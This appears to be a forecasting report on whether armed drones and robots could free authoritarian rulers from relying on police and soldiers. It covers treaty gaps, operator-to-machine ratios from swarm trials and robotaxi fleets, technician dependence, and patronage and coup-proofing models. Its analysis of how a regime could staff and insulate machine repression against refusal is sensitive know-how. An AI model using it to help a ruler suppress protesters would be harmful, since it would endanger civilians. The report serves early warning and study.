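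The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. As amended, the convention covers civil wars as well as wars between states, but Article 1 excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. Unless governments widen that scope, new rules under the convention would not apply to police who used autonomous weapons against a demonstration. The rules would not restrict remote-controlled weapons either, so they would not cover the drones in Tirana and probably would not cover those in Haiti, even if the fighting there counts as an armed conflict.

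Chemical weapons law has a similar gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a government to drop tear gas on its own citizens for riot control but forbids using it as a method of warfare. Human rights law still limits the force that police may use, but it depends heavily on national courts, which are weakest in the regimes of most concern to this report.

An agreement in Geneva on autonomous weapons would be poor evidence that repression will keep needing people. A government could sign a treaty in good faith and keep a soldier in control of every weapon on the battlefield, while building autonomous machines for its interior ministry. Its position on whether the rules should cover policing would be a better indicator than whether it signs.

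#### New units that answer to the ruler

Shortening the chain of command can matter more than changing the law, because it removes people who might object. When an order passes through a police chief, a regional commander and a unit captain, three people have a chance to delay it. If the prime minister's office controls the drone unit directly, it may have to persuade only the unit's head and the pilots. Haiti's drone task force was under the direct control of the prime minister's office and had foreign staff and its own weapons.

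New units under a ruler's direct control are common, however, and most have nothing to do with machines. Russia created its National Guard in 2016, when there was little prospect of robots replacing riot police. Rulers create such forces to guard against coups or to settle rivalries between ministries. A new unit is a stronger warning sign when it has its own armed machines, its own pilots and technicians, and an exemption from the inspectors who oversee other police, because each of these removes a group of outsiders who could obstruct an order.

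#### Before use or after it

| Case | First known use | Change in rules or command | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | July 2016 | No policy on armed robots | Use |
| San Francisco | None | Approval in November 2022, reversed in December | Rule |
| Haiti | 1 March 2025 | Task force created two days earlier | Command change |
| Albania | November 2026 | Wider police powers in October, with no known link to drones | Unclear |

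On 29 October 2026 the Albanian government approved wider police powers and raised fines for protesters to more than $6,000, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026). A month later, drones dropped gas. Nothing links the measures to the drones, and governments facing months of protest often tighten the law, so the measures showed at most that the government intended to be tougher.

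In Haiti the command change came first, but only by two days, which is too short a warning to be useful. Outsiders learned of the task force and its drones at about the same time, so in practice the task force's creation was a coincident indicator. A longer warning might have come from abroad, because Vectus needed American permission to sell its services. Governments that buy foreign weapons often depend on an export licence from a country with a freer press and a more inquisitive legislature than their own.

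Published permission to use armed machines therefore works best as an early warning in places like San Francisco, where police have to ask for it and voters can object. Governments there are also the least likely to use machines to stay in power when their own forces refuse orders en masse. A ruler who controls the courts can deploy the machines first and legalise them later, or never, so the absence of a law permitting them is weak evidence that they won't be used. If such a regime does publish rules, the most telling change would be the removal of an existing requirement that a person approve each use of force against people inside the country, because a police force that only wanted to keep its officers at a safe distance could leave that requirement in place.

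## How many people it takes to run the machines

A ruler who owns 1,000 armed machines still needs people to run them, and each of those people can refuse. Every explosive drone in Haiti has its own pilot, so a fleet of 1,000 flown the same way would need 1,000 willing pilots. If one person could run 100 machines, ten people would be enough. The operator-to-machine ratio is the number of people controlling machines divided by the number of machines in use. For a fleet of a given size, it sets the minimum number of people who must stay loyal.

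A low ratio of operators to machines helps a ruler because 50 dependable people are easier to find than 5,000, which is also the advantage of a small loyal guard. The low ratio does not by itself reduce the effect of refusals. If 60 per cent of the operators refuse and the others are already fully occupied, the fleet loses 60 per cent of its strength, whether it has 50 operators or 5,000.

### Neglect time and interaction time

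Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can run, which is the ratio turned upside down. The usual formula is:

machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines neglect time as how long a machine can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand the machine's situation, decide what it should do and give it instructions. The 1 in the formula is the machine the operator is dealing with, and the rest is the number of other machines that can run unattended in the meantime.

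Suppose a police drone can patrol for 10 minutes without help and then needs 30 seconds of an operator's attention. While one drone patrols, its operator can attend to 20 others, so each operator can run 21 drones and a fleet of 1,000 needs 48 operators. In a riot, smoke blocks the cameras, people throw things and commanders keep changing their orders. If each drone can then patrol for only one minute before it needs a minute of attention, an operator can run only two, and the same fleet needs 500 operators. A regime that hired 48 operators after a successful trial on quiet streets would have less than a tenth of the number it needed in a riot.

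In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a simple robot drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits for instructions. Packing the obstacles more densely reduces its neglect time because it stops sooner, but a larger field makes no difference if the obstacles are equally far apart. Moving obstacles make the task harder still, and in a riot they would include people trying to disable the machine.

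The "acceptable level" of performance is also a choice. A police force that must account for every injury will tell its operators to check each machine often. A regime that does not care whom it hurts can leave its machines alone for longer, so it may need fewer operators for the same equipment. Easier tasks also require fewer operators. One person can look after many drones that hover and film, but that is little evidence of how many the same person could direct in a fight.

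Experiments suggest the formula is too optimistic. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress alone. This overestimated how long people left the robots alone in practice. Users stepped in when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave it short, safe instructions because they did not trust it with longer ones.

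Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command, and divided that by interaction time. Both formulas give the same number of machines if the robot keeps working while the operator instructs it. If the robot waits idle during instruction, the newer formula gives one fewer. In the riot example, the operator would still look after two drones, but only one would be working at any moment.

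Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to grow with the fleet, because the operator has to work out which machine needs help and remember what it was doing. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common models and found that both overestimate how many machines one person can run. It attributes the error to trust. The number of machines a person runs falls further below the maximum as the gap widens between what a robot can do alone and what the operator believes it can do. Better machines might therefore take some time to reduce the number of operators.

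### When many machines need help at once

The basic formula leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding waiting time to the bottom of the fraction:

machines per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

A machine may wait because its operator is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem. To measure both kinds of delay, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on missions to destroy air defences. Including the delays lowered the estimate of how many drones one person can supervise by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much help the software gave. Well over half of the waiting time came from problems the operator had not noticed.

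The 36 per cent cut came from the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But they suggest that automating the decision to fire does not stop operators from losing track of their machines.

Adding a wait to the earlier example gives these figures:

| Illustrative figures | Calm patrol | Riot |
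|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Interaction time | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| Operators for 1,000 machines, without waiting | 48 | 500 |
| Waiting time | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| Machines per operator, with waiting | 11 | 1.5 |
| Operators for 1,000 machines, with waiting | 91 | 667 |

Even the corrected formula uses averages, which don't show how much help the robots need at the busiest times. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated, from tests of a single robot, that one person helping ten robots learn tasks such as handling a test tube would be busy only 9 to 31 per cent of the time. It cautioned that these averages put no limit on how many robots might request help at once, or on how long they would wait.

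In a riot, one event can affect every machine in the area, for example when smoke drifts across a square or someone jams a radio frequency. If all 21 of an operator's drones need a minute of help at the same moment, the last one waits 20 minutes.

*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, NASA, 2025) examines teams of pilots who jointly manage a larger number of aircraft. A team can handle problems that arise at different times better than the same people working separately, because whoever is free can help the next aircraft. It loses this advantage when every aircraft needs help at once.

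### Robotaxis in a blackout

Robotaxis show how few people can remotely support a large fleet outside a laboratory. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles. The assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer questions sent by the cars, which can reject the answers. Keeping 70 posts filled day and night takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week, so the company relies on many more assistants than are on duty at any one time.

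Outsiders cannot calculate how long a self-driving car can run without human attention (its neglect time), because they do not know how often the cars request help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies how often this happens, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). An interior ministry is unlikely to tell forecasters more about its own machines.

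On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

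*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

Nobody was attacking the cars in San Francisco, but in Los Angeles in June 2025, protesters set several Waymo cars on fire, and the company stopped serving the area. Unlike a taxi company, a regime trying to hold those streets cannot withdraw and wait for calm.

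The ratio of 43 cars to one assistant is still impressive, since it comes from daily work on public roads. It shows that a few hundred people can supervise thousands of machines when most of them run without problems most of the time. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept meeting situations they had no script for. Protesters would try to create such situations.

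### What the swarm demonstrations showed

Military researchers have reached much higher numbers in trials. The best documented come from OFFSET, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA paid two teams to build swarms of small drones and ground robots for fighting in cities. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one operator on the team from the arms company Northrop Grumman controlled 174 machines at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, at a mock town on a Tennessee army base in November 2021.

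The operator drew areas and routes on a map and chose a tactic, such as scanning buildings from above, but did not steer the machines. Software divided the work among them. Because one instruction covers dozens of machines, the interaction time per machine in the formula becomes very small.

The operator was part of a team of 13 or 14 people. A commander planned the mission, an engineer monitored the network and the machines' condition, and a field officer ran the logistics with eight or nine support staff. Another engineer came from the company that supplied the network. The team ran 174 machines together, which is 12 or 13 per person. It had brought 274 machines to the base to do this, and it repaired damaged ones during the two-week event.

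The task was mostly reconnaissance. Printed markers stood in for enemies, bombs and bystanders, and the team had maps of the buildings, walls and power lines. The ground robots could not locate themselves or steer precisely enough to enter buildings reliably, so the team largely sat out the later phases, which involved raiding buildings and seizing ground. A regime would need people or machines to do that work. The trial is therefore good evidence that one person can direct a large search, but not that one person can direct the suppression of an uprising.

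The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, measured the strain on its operator. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) found that the operator's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, although the operator still completed the missions. Adams said in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that the overload typically lasted three to five minutes and came in stressful conditions, such as a day with 29-mile-an-hour winds.

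The research team withstood short overloads, but its opponents were printed markers. A crowd or a group of defecting soldiers could do a great deal of damage in five minutes.

The vehicles also got in one another's way. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the Raytheon team planned for at least 250 vehicles at the final exercise but had 183, and that buildings and narrow passages caused congestion among them. A city under curfew also has many narrow passages, so lack of space may limit how many machines a regime can use before a shortage of operators does.

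#### China's 200 drones

In January 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV described a test by the military's National University of Defence Technology. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) reports that one person could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. The drones divided scouting, decoy and attack roles among themselves, and software helped them plan their own routes when their signals were jammed. In another Chinese demonstration in 2026, one person controlled 96 drones.

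If the anti-jamming software works, it would lengthen neglect time when a regime most needs it, so it matters more than the headline number. But the broadcast left out most of what a forecaster needs to know. The footage showed researchers monitoring the drones on a screen, and somebody had to load and drive the launch vehicles. The military also chose what to broadcast and has reasons to impress rivals abroad.

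Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), analysts at the Asia Society, gave more attention to how the Chinese military has made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements instead of an occasional exercise. Regular training would gradually produce people who can run these systems without researchers beside them.

### Routine use in Ukraine and by police

Both sides in Ukraine have strong reasons to save operators, and drones have been central to the fighting for years. Yet *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, by a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI, judged in 2026 that neither side had used swarms "on any meaningful scale". It described the available technology as one operator running several machines, not a group of drones that reacts collectively to new situations.

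The same article calls Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025, a sign of the technology's potential. The attack used 117 drones with software that helped to fly them and recognise targets. President Volodymyr Zelensky said a corresponding number of operators took part. The software could in principle have reduced the number of operators, but it instead helped each one hit a difficult target, so it complemented human labour.

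RUSI also gives a reason not to rely on swarms being adopted slowly. Forecasts that treat present limits as permanent have done badly in this field. A 2007 study predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even if they were perfectly autonomous, but by 2026 one person could control 100.

Police drones need fewer people to operate them than they once did. When police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, a pilot stood on the launch roof while an officer at headquarters directed the flight. Newer drones wait in automatic charging docks and fly themselves to an address. American rules still forbid one person from flying several drones at once without special approval, but some police programmes have that approval and assign several drones to one pilot.

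These programmes are routine, so they are better evidence than a trial. But their pilots usually send an unarmed camera drone to a burglary or a car crash. Over a riot, people would have to watch each drone's video closely and decide when to drop gas.

Research on larger civilian fleets uses similar numbers. *FleetScape* (2026) tested pilots with fleets of 5, 10 and 15 inspection drones after finding that each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. A manual takeover took about 38 seconds. If every intervention took that long, one pilot could run about seven drones.

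| Case | Setting | Machines per operator | People the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northrop Grumman swarm, 2021 | Demonstration | 174 | 12 or 13 others on site |
| Chinese fixed-wing swarm, 2026 | Demonstration | More than 200 | Launch crews and monitoring staff, number unknown |
| Waymo, 2026 | Routine, no organised opponent | About 43 | Other shifts, depot workers and engineers |
| Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | Combat | About 1 | Planners, technicians and people who moved the drones |
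| Haiti's explosive drones, 2025–26 | Combat | 1 | Explosives crews and police on the ground |

Each operator controls far fewer machines in combat than in demonstrations. Part of the gap exists because armies and police mostly use older, cheaper and simpler machines than research teams do. That part could close quickly if the better software became cheap. One operator running dozens of armed machines in a real fight would be a much stronger indicator than another record in a trial.

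### Counting everyone

Operators are often a small part of the workforce that runs the machines. In Ukraine, according to RUSI, drivers, engineers, bomb-makers and specialists in communications and electronic warfare support each drone operator. RUSI therefore considers it misleading to say, as people often do, that drone forces make up less than 5 per cent of Ukraine's military.

Larger drones need even more people. The US Air Force estimated in 2011 that keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, including mechanics and the analysts who studied its video. That is more than many crewed aircraft need.

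Small drones need less maintenance, but their batteries run down quickly. Adams estimated that an ordinary commercial drone could fly for about 20 minutes. Her team's software could automatically send out a replacement drone when a battery ran low, but the returning drone still needed a new battery. Keeping 1,000 such drones in the air would take 3,000 battery changes an hour. At two minutes each, that is full-time work for 100 people.

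In the riot example, the fleet needs 667 operators and 100 battery changers. If another 50 people handle repairs, the network and software faults, 817 people are on duty at a time. An uprising continues overnight, so the regime needs two 12-hour shifts, or roughly 1,634 people. That is more than the number of machines, and the calm formula would have predicted only 48.

Full autonomy would remove the 667 operators from each shift but not the other 150. The regime would still need 300 people over two shifts, plus others to guard the depots and deliver supplies.

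Machines can also do some of this work. At the OFFSET trial, Taranta and colleagues tested a trailer that stored, charged and launched drones automatically. It worked best when launching a few drones or launching them one after another, because its two landing pads became congested when many had to take off together. The team expected to need fewer field staff as the equipment matured. The team also updated the software on 50 machines in 5 to 15 minutes, although calibrating them remained laborious.

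Support work is easy to overlook because companies rarely advertise it. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a worker at a Waymo depot who cleans up after passengers. The count of 70 remote assistants excludes such workers. Similarly, a security ministry could announce that ten officers run its drone fleet while a contractor employs 300 people to keep it flying.

### Whether dependence only moves to technicians

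One objection to the idea that machines could free rulers from human enforcers is that people must still maintain the machines. On this view, a ruler who replaces soldiers with machines depends on technicians instead, and they can also refuse to obey.

The Iranian revolution gives the objection some support. In February 1979, air force technicians called homafaran mutinied at a base in Tehran and fought the shah's Imperial Guard. Civilians joined them and took weapons from the armouries, and within two days the army declared itself neutral and the regime fell. The air force had needed the technicians because it had so much advanced American equipment, though it had not hired them to face crowds.

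The strength of the objection today depends partly on how many technicians the machines need. If 1,634 people running 1,000 machines can do work that once took tens of thousands, the ruler can choose them far more selectively. But no one knows whether 1,000 machines could do that much, and a large country might need 50,000. At the riot ratios above, 50,000 machines would need crews of more than 80,000 people, and the ruler would again depend on a mass force. At 300 people per 1,000 autonomous machines, the crews would number 15,000, closer to the size of a praetorian guard.

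It also matters how soon a walkout would take effect and how quickly the regime could find replacements. A refusal that stops the machines after six months does not help people who are in the streets this week. The following estimates are rough and assume small battery-powered drones:

| People who refuse | When the machines would suffer | How easily a regime could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Within minutes, unless the machines are autonomous | Days to months of training |
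| Battery and ammunition crews | Within an hour | A few hours of training for batteries, longer for explosives |
| Network engineers | At the next serious fault, or at once with sabotage | Hard at short notice |
| Repair crews | Over several days | Weeks of training |
| Software developers | Over weeks or months | Hard, but rarely urgent |
| Suppliers of parts | When stocks run out | Depends on other suppliers and on foreign governments |

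Some of the workers whose absence would disrupt the machines soonest may be easy to replace. Almost anyone can learn to change a battery, so a regime could order clerks or loyal party members to do it. RUSI expects that operators will need little training to send out groups of drones on planned routes. At the OFFSET trial, by contrast, everyone in the main roles was an expert in the system, and all but one had taken part in earlier field experiments. A regime whose machines still need such experts cannot simply staff them with whoever remains loyal.

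Some of the work can also move abroad. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, where signals take about 250 milliseconds to reach them, compared with 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Distant staff are therefore better suited to approving a machine's proposals, such as its choice of targets, than to steering it.

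Foreign operators, like the contractors in Haiti, would have fewer ties to the crowd. But they would need a working connection, and governments often shut down communications during unrest. The government of the country they work from could also order them to stop. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only Waymo's American response team could move a stopped vehicle. A cautious ruler might similarly let only domestic operators fire weapons. The machines would still need people on site to change their batteries.

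Technicians may have more power to halt the system than soldiers do, because one engineer who disables the control software could stop the entire fleet, while a soldier who goes home takes only one rifle out of action. Taranta and colleagues acknowledged that the program that assigned tasks to their machines was a single point of failure, and planned to spread its work across the machines. Manufacturers may also keep a way to switch their products off. In 2022 Russian troops took farm vehicles from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, but found that someone had locked them remotely.

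A ruler can reduce this danger by buying from several suppliers, duplicating the control centre and requiring two people to approve any software change. Each measure gives a single engineer less power but adds people or cost, as maintaining rival armies does in ordinary coup-proofing. A larger technical staff therefore does not always mean greater dependence, because the ruler may have given more people access to the central controls to protect the fleet against refusal.

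Technicians are probably also less likely than soldiers to refuse to take part. A mechanic may not know whether a drone will film traffic or gas protesters, and each technician contributes only a small part of the result. Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition hired relatively more people for desk jobs, where they seldom confront anyone.

The objection holds for present machines, which need many people close at hand, some of them hard to replace. It weakens as machines need less attention and ordinary loyalists can do the remaining jobs. The technicians could restrain the ruler only if enough of them were willing to stop the machines in time, and a regime would have far fewer people to screen for that willingness.

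### The figure to look for

The number of machines per operator is easy to advertise and easy to misread. A better measure would count everyone and only the hours that matter:

people per machine-hour = hours worked by all the people needed / hours of contested operation by the machines.

"All the people needed" means everyone whose absence would stop or badly weaken the machines before an uprising ended. This includes battery crews and network engineers, but not the designer of a chip the regime already owns. "Contested operation" means time a machine spends doing its job while people try to stop it. Hours in a warehouse or on a quiet patrol do not count.

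The OFFSET trial illustrates the calculation, although it had no real opponents. If all 174 machines had run for the full 3.5 hours, the total would have been 609 machine-hours. The 13 or 14 people on the team each worked about 4.5 hours, including an hour of preparation, or roughly 60 person-hours in total. That is about 0.1 person-hours per machine-hour, or one person for every ten machines. The true figure was higher because not every machine ran throughout. For the Predator, 168 people working 40 hours a week come to 40 person-hours per machine-hour. In the riot example, the figure is about 0.8.

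The measure allows fair comparisons only between machines that do similar work. A Predator watches a whole district while a small drone watches a street corner, so a fall from 40 to 0.1 would not mean that a regime needed 400 times fewer people. A fall in the number of people needed for the same task, such as keeping a crowd out of one square for a day, would matter.

No government publishes this figure, so outsiders will have to estimate it. Footage of an exercise may show how many people surround each launch vehicle. Maintenance contracts often specify how many staff a supplier must station on site. Job advertisements can also help, as they do with police headcounts. Estimates should include contractors and people on other shifts.

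The best evidence will come late, because a regime accumulates hours of contested operation only by using its machines against people who resist. Exercises could provide an earlier estimate if an opposing team is free to jam, block and damage the machines. The Chinese military already trains against simulated waves of attack drones, but that is practice for war. Exercises would be more revealing if a riot-control force held them repeatedly against mock crowds that fought back, with fewer people running the machines each time.

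## Pay and privileges of the security forces

Patronage is the pay, privileges, business interests and legal protection that a regime gives its security forces in return for loyalty. If machines let a regime put down unrest with fewer people, it may have fewer people to keep loyal. A regime that no longer needed its enforcers could eventually reduce all of these benefits, and outsiders can see some of the spending on them.

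### Why rulers pay for loyalty

Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, explains patronage in terms of whose support a ruler needs. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules. The winning coalition is the group within it whose support the ruler needs to keep office. In an autocracy this group is small and usually includes senior officers. To stay in power, the ruler has to give its members at least as much as a challenger could credibly offer them.

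A challenger's offers are worth less than they seem, because a new ruler may drop the people who helped. If a ruler needs 300 backers and can choose them from a selectorate (the pool of potential backers) of 10,000, a defector has only a 3 per cent chance of a lasting place in the next coalition. The present ruler can therefore pay less than the challenger promises and keep the difference.

That saving disappears if the ruler's own backers fear losing their places. In a worked example from *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024), backers who were sure of keeping their places each received private benefits worth 43 units, and the ruler had about 20,800 units left to spend freely. When backers were as unsure of their future under the ruler as under a challenger, each received 52 units and the ruler had nothing left, partly because spending on public goods also had to rise.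 An officer who expects a machine to take over the job is in a similar position, so news of automation could raise the pay needed to keep officers loyal before the machines lower it.

### What a soldier's loyalty costs

Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, modelled a rich elite that uses an army to prevent democracy. In each period the soldiers can obey or attempt a coup. If they attempt one, they lose that period's pay. They succeed with probability *γ* and from then on pay themselves *R*, the most the state can raise for each soldier. If they fail, the country becomes a democracy and they live as ordinary workers on an income of *a*. The factor *β*, between 0 and 1, measures how much they value income in the next period compared with income now. The lowest wage that prevents a coup is:

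*w* = *β* × [*γR* + (1 − *γ*)*a*].

The part in brackets is the average income soldiers could expect after attempting a coup. It is discounted slightly because it starts a period later. Suppose that *β* is 0.9, *R* is 10, *a* is 2 and a coup has an even chance of success. The ruler must then pay each soldier 5.4, nearly three times a worker's income. If machines guarding the palace cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, the wage falls to about 2.5. Under this model, patronage should therefore shrink as machines reduce the soldiers' power to harm the ruler.

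The formula does not include how well soldiers suppress protests. Their effectiveness affects whether the elite wants an army at all, since an army that represses badly is not worth its cost. If machines took over riot control but did nothing to protect the ruler from a coup, the ruler might want to dismiss the soldiers. Each soldier would still have to be paid as much as before until dismissed.

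A smaller force can also be almost as expensive as a large one. In the example, 100,000 soldiers would share a million units after a successful coup. If 10,000 soldiers with powerful machines had the same even chance of success, each would get 100 units if the coup succeeded, and the wage needed to keep them loyal would rise from 5.4 to 45.9. The force would shrink by 90 per cent, but the total wage bill would fall by only 15 per cent. The model therefore implies that a regime relying on a few loyal guards and their machines would pay those guards very highly. For total patronage to fall much further, the ruler would also have to become safer from the guards.

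Heather Roff applied selectorate theory to autonomous weapons in a March 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. Roff observed that a ruler doesn't have to give weapons money or status and won't face demands from them for higher pay. The ruler might even use the weapons to intimidate members of the winning coalition rather than reward them. Roff accepted that institutions consist of people who want something in return for their support, but replied that every system of oppression so far had relied on human beings, so past experience might not be a reliable guide.

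A reader's comment under the post described a nearer-term possibility. Riot-control robots might still need remote operators, but a ruler could gather the operators in a few buildings, record everything they did and have a few armed loyalists guard them. Unarmed operators under guard would have little chance of staging a coup, so by Acemoglu and colleagues' formula the ruler would not have to pay them much to keep them loyal.

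### Whether money prevents coups

The prediction depends on pay buying loyalty, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Military spending as a coup-proofing strategy* (Sabaté, Espuelas and Herranz-Loncán, 2017) reviews five cross-country studies. One, of 153 countries from 1963 to 1999, found that coups were less likely where military spending was high. Another, of 143 countries over a similar period, found fewer coup attempts where spending per head was higher, but no link with total spending. A third found a link only in Africa. The other two, which covered 158 countries and 88 developing countries, found no statistically significant link.

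High defence spending can also be a result of coups. In *Coups d'état and Defense Spending*, Bove and Nisticò compared countries that had coups with artificial comparison cases built by combining data from other countries. They found that successful coups led to large increases in defence spending. A generous budget may therefore be the army's reward for a past coup, and it doesn't necessarily protect the ruler from another.

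Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, tested 66 proposed causes of coups using data from 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran more than three million regressions to see which causes predicted coups regardless of the other factors included. Slow economic growth and political instability did, but characteristics of the military, including measures to prevent coups, did not. Gassebner and colleagues caution that the test is very demanding and that a factor that fails it may still have an effect.

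The results may conflict partly because defence budgets are a poor measure of patronage. A new warship and a bonus for colonels both count as military spending. Sabaté and colleagues therefore reconstructed what Spain paid its officers between 1850 and 1915. Spain averaged more than one coup every four years between 1833 and 1874, but had only four attempts from 1874 to 1922, all of which failed. Total military spending per officer was roughly flat until the early twentieth century, but officers' average pay rose faster than the pay of civil engineers and senior postal workers.

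Most of the increase came through allowances and promotions. Basic salaries hardly changed in the early years of the new regime, so a forecaster who followed only the published pay scales would have missed the increase. The Spanish case is suggestive, but we cannot isolate the effect of pay because the two main parties agreed after 1874 to take turns in government, which gave politicians much less reason to ask generals for help. The army still seized power in 1923, after decades of better pay.

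The measures that prevent a coup may depend on who would lead it. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) used data on officers' salaries and public spending in the Middle East and North Africa. They found that spending a larger share of the budget on defence, and having rival forces watch the army, were more effective against coups by elite officers, while higher social spending reduced the risk from lower-ranking combat officers. A ruler who protects the generals' privileges but cuts services for everyone else could therefore still face a coup by captains and majors.

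Pay also does much less to keep soldiers loyal once they expect the regime to fall, since a fallen regime can't pay them. Bashar al-Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for Syria's career soldiers on 4 December 2024 and lost power four days later.

Together, the studies give moderate support to the idea that well-paid officers are less likely to stage coups. They provide much less evidence about whether pay makes a constable or conscript obey an order to fire on a crowd, because they count coups, and most enforcers who refuse orders are not trying to take power. A fall in pay is therefore weaker evidence that a ruler has stopped worrying about refusal than that the ruler has stopped worrying about coups.

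### Surveillance and benefits to citizens

Rulers also buy off citizens, and there is evidence that technology has reduced these payments. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that a dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from everyone else has to keep the whole population reasonably content. Digital surveillance identifies the opponents, so the government can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

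Xu used a difference-in-differences design to compare how Chinese counties changed after adopting digital surveillance with how other counties changed over the same period. In the counties that adopted it, spending on public security and arrests of political activists rose, while the provision of public goods fell.

The study concerns benefits to citizens, not enforcers. It supports the broader idea that regimes stop buying the cooperation of people they can control in other ways. But the security forces' budgets grew, which suggests that the idea does not hold for them. Similarly, the government in Xinjiang offered police recruits attractive pay while it was installing cameras.

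### What outsiders can observe

Patronage takes many forms, and a regime can cut one while increasing another.

| Measure | Change that would fit falling dependence on enforcers | Another common explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay relative to civilian wages | Enforcers fall behind civilians with similar education | Inflation, or a boom in private wages |
| Arrears | Enforcers wait for their pay while machine suppliers receive theirs | The state has run out of cash |
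| Pensions | New recruits get worse terms than serving enforcers | An ageing population |
| Housing | The state sells police or army homes and builds no more | Bases have moved |
| Business holdings | Officers lose companies, land or import licences | Privatisation, often as a condition of a loan |
| Immunity from prosecution | Courts begin to try enforcers for abuses or corruption | A purge, or real legal reform |
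| Recruitment standards | The force takes fewer people and can be choosier | High unemployment brings better applicants |
| Number of rival forces | The ruler merges forces that used to watch one another | Cost-cutting, or preparation for war |

The most useful pay figure is security forces' pay relative to civilian wages, because inflation can make a cut in real pay look like a generous rise. The comparison should include allowances and be between similar people. Sabaté and colleagues, for example, compared Spanish officers with judges in Madrid.

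Rival forces could be an especially informative indicator because they are expensive and risky to maintain. De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) found that coups were less likely to succeed where rulers used presidential guards, militarised police or militias to balance the army. But these forces also caused resentment that could provoke new coup attempts, and they could turn a coup into a civil war. A ruler whose machines provided the same protection would have good reason to merge the rival forces. A new drone unit, however, may just be another rival force.

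Recent figures give little sign that rulers are cutting rewards. Iran's government proposed roughly tripling its military budget for the year that began in March 2025, though some of the increase only offset high inflation and much of it may have gone on weapons rather than pay. Business holdings are clearer evidence. Reuters reported in December 2024 that the Revolutionary Guards controlled up to half of Iran's oil exports, compared with about a fifth three years earlier. A regime that was ceasing to need the Guards would probably not let them take over so much of its main source of income.

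In 2025 Russia advertised large signing bonuses for contract soldiers in Ukraine and pay of at least 210,000 roubles a month, about twice the average wage. Pay in its understaffed police force lagged behind. Average pay across all Russian security forces would hide this difference and mostly reflect the demand for soldiers in a foreign war.

A fall in the share of a defence budget spent on personnel is not enough to show that soldiers are losing their rewards. In China, according to the government's 2019 defence white paper, that share fell from 35 to 31 per cent between 2010 and 2017, while the share spent on equipment rose from 33 to 41 per cent. Spending on personnel still rose by 73 per cent in cash terms, because the whole budget nearly doubled. The 2025 budget rose 7.2 per cent to about 1.78 trillion yuan, but the announced total does not separate out spending on personnel.

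### Telling one cut from another

A ruler may cut patronage because enforcers matter less, but most cuts have other causes. The facts around a cut can help to identify the cause:

| Cause of the cut | Who loses | Spending on machines | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcers matter less | Units whose work machines can do | Protected or rising | Rewards stay low after revenue recovers |
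| Fiscal crisis | Most people on the state payroll | Usually falls too | Rewards recover with revenue |
| Sanctions | Units and firms that depend on foreign trade or banks | Imports fall or become dearer | Smuggling may create new rewards |
| Purge | Named officers and their allies | Little change | Successors receive the same privileges |

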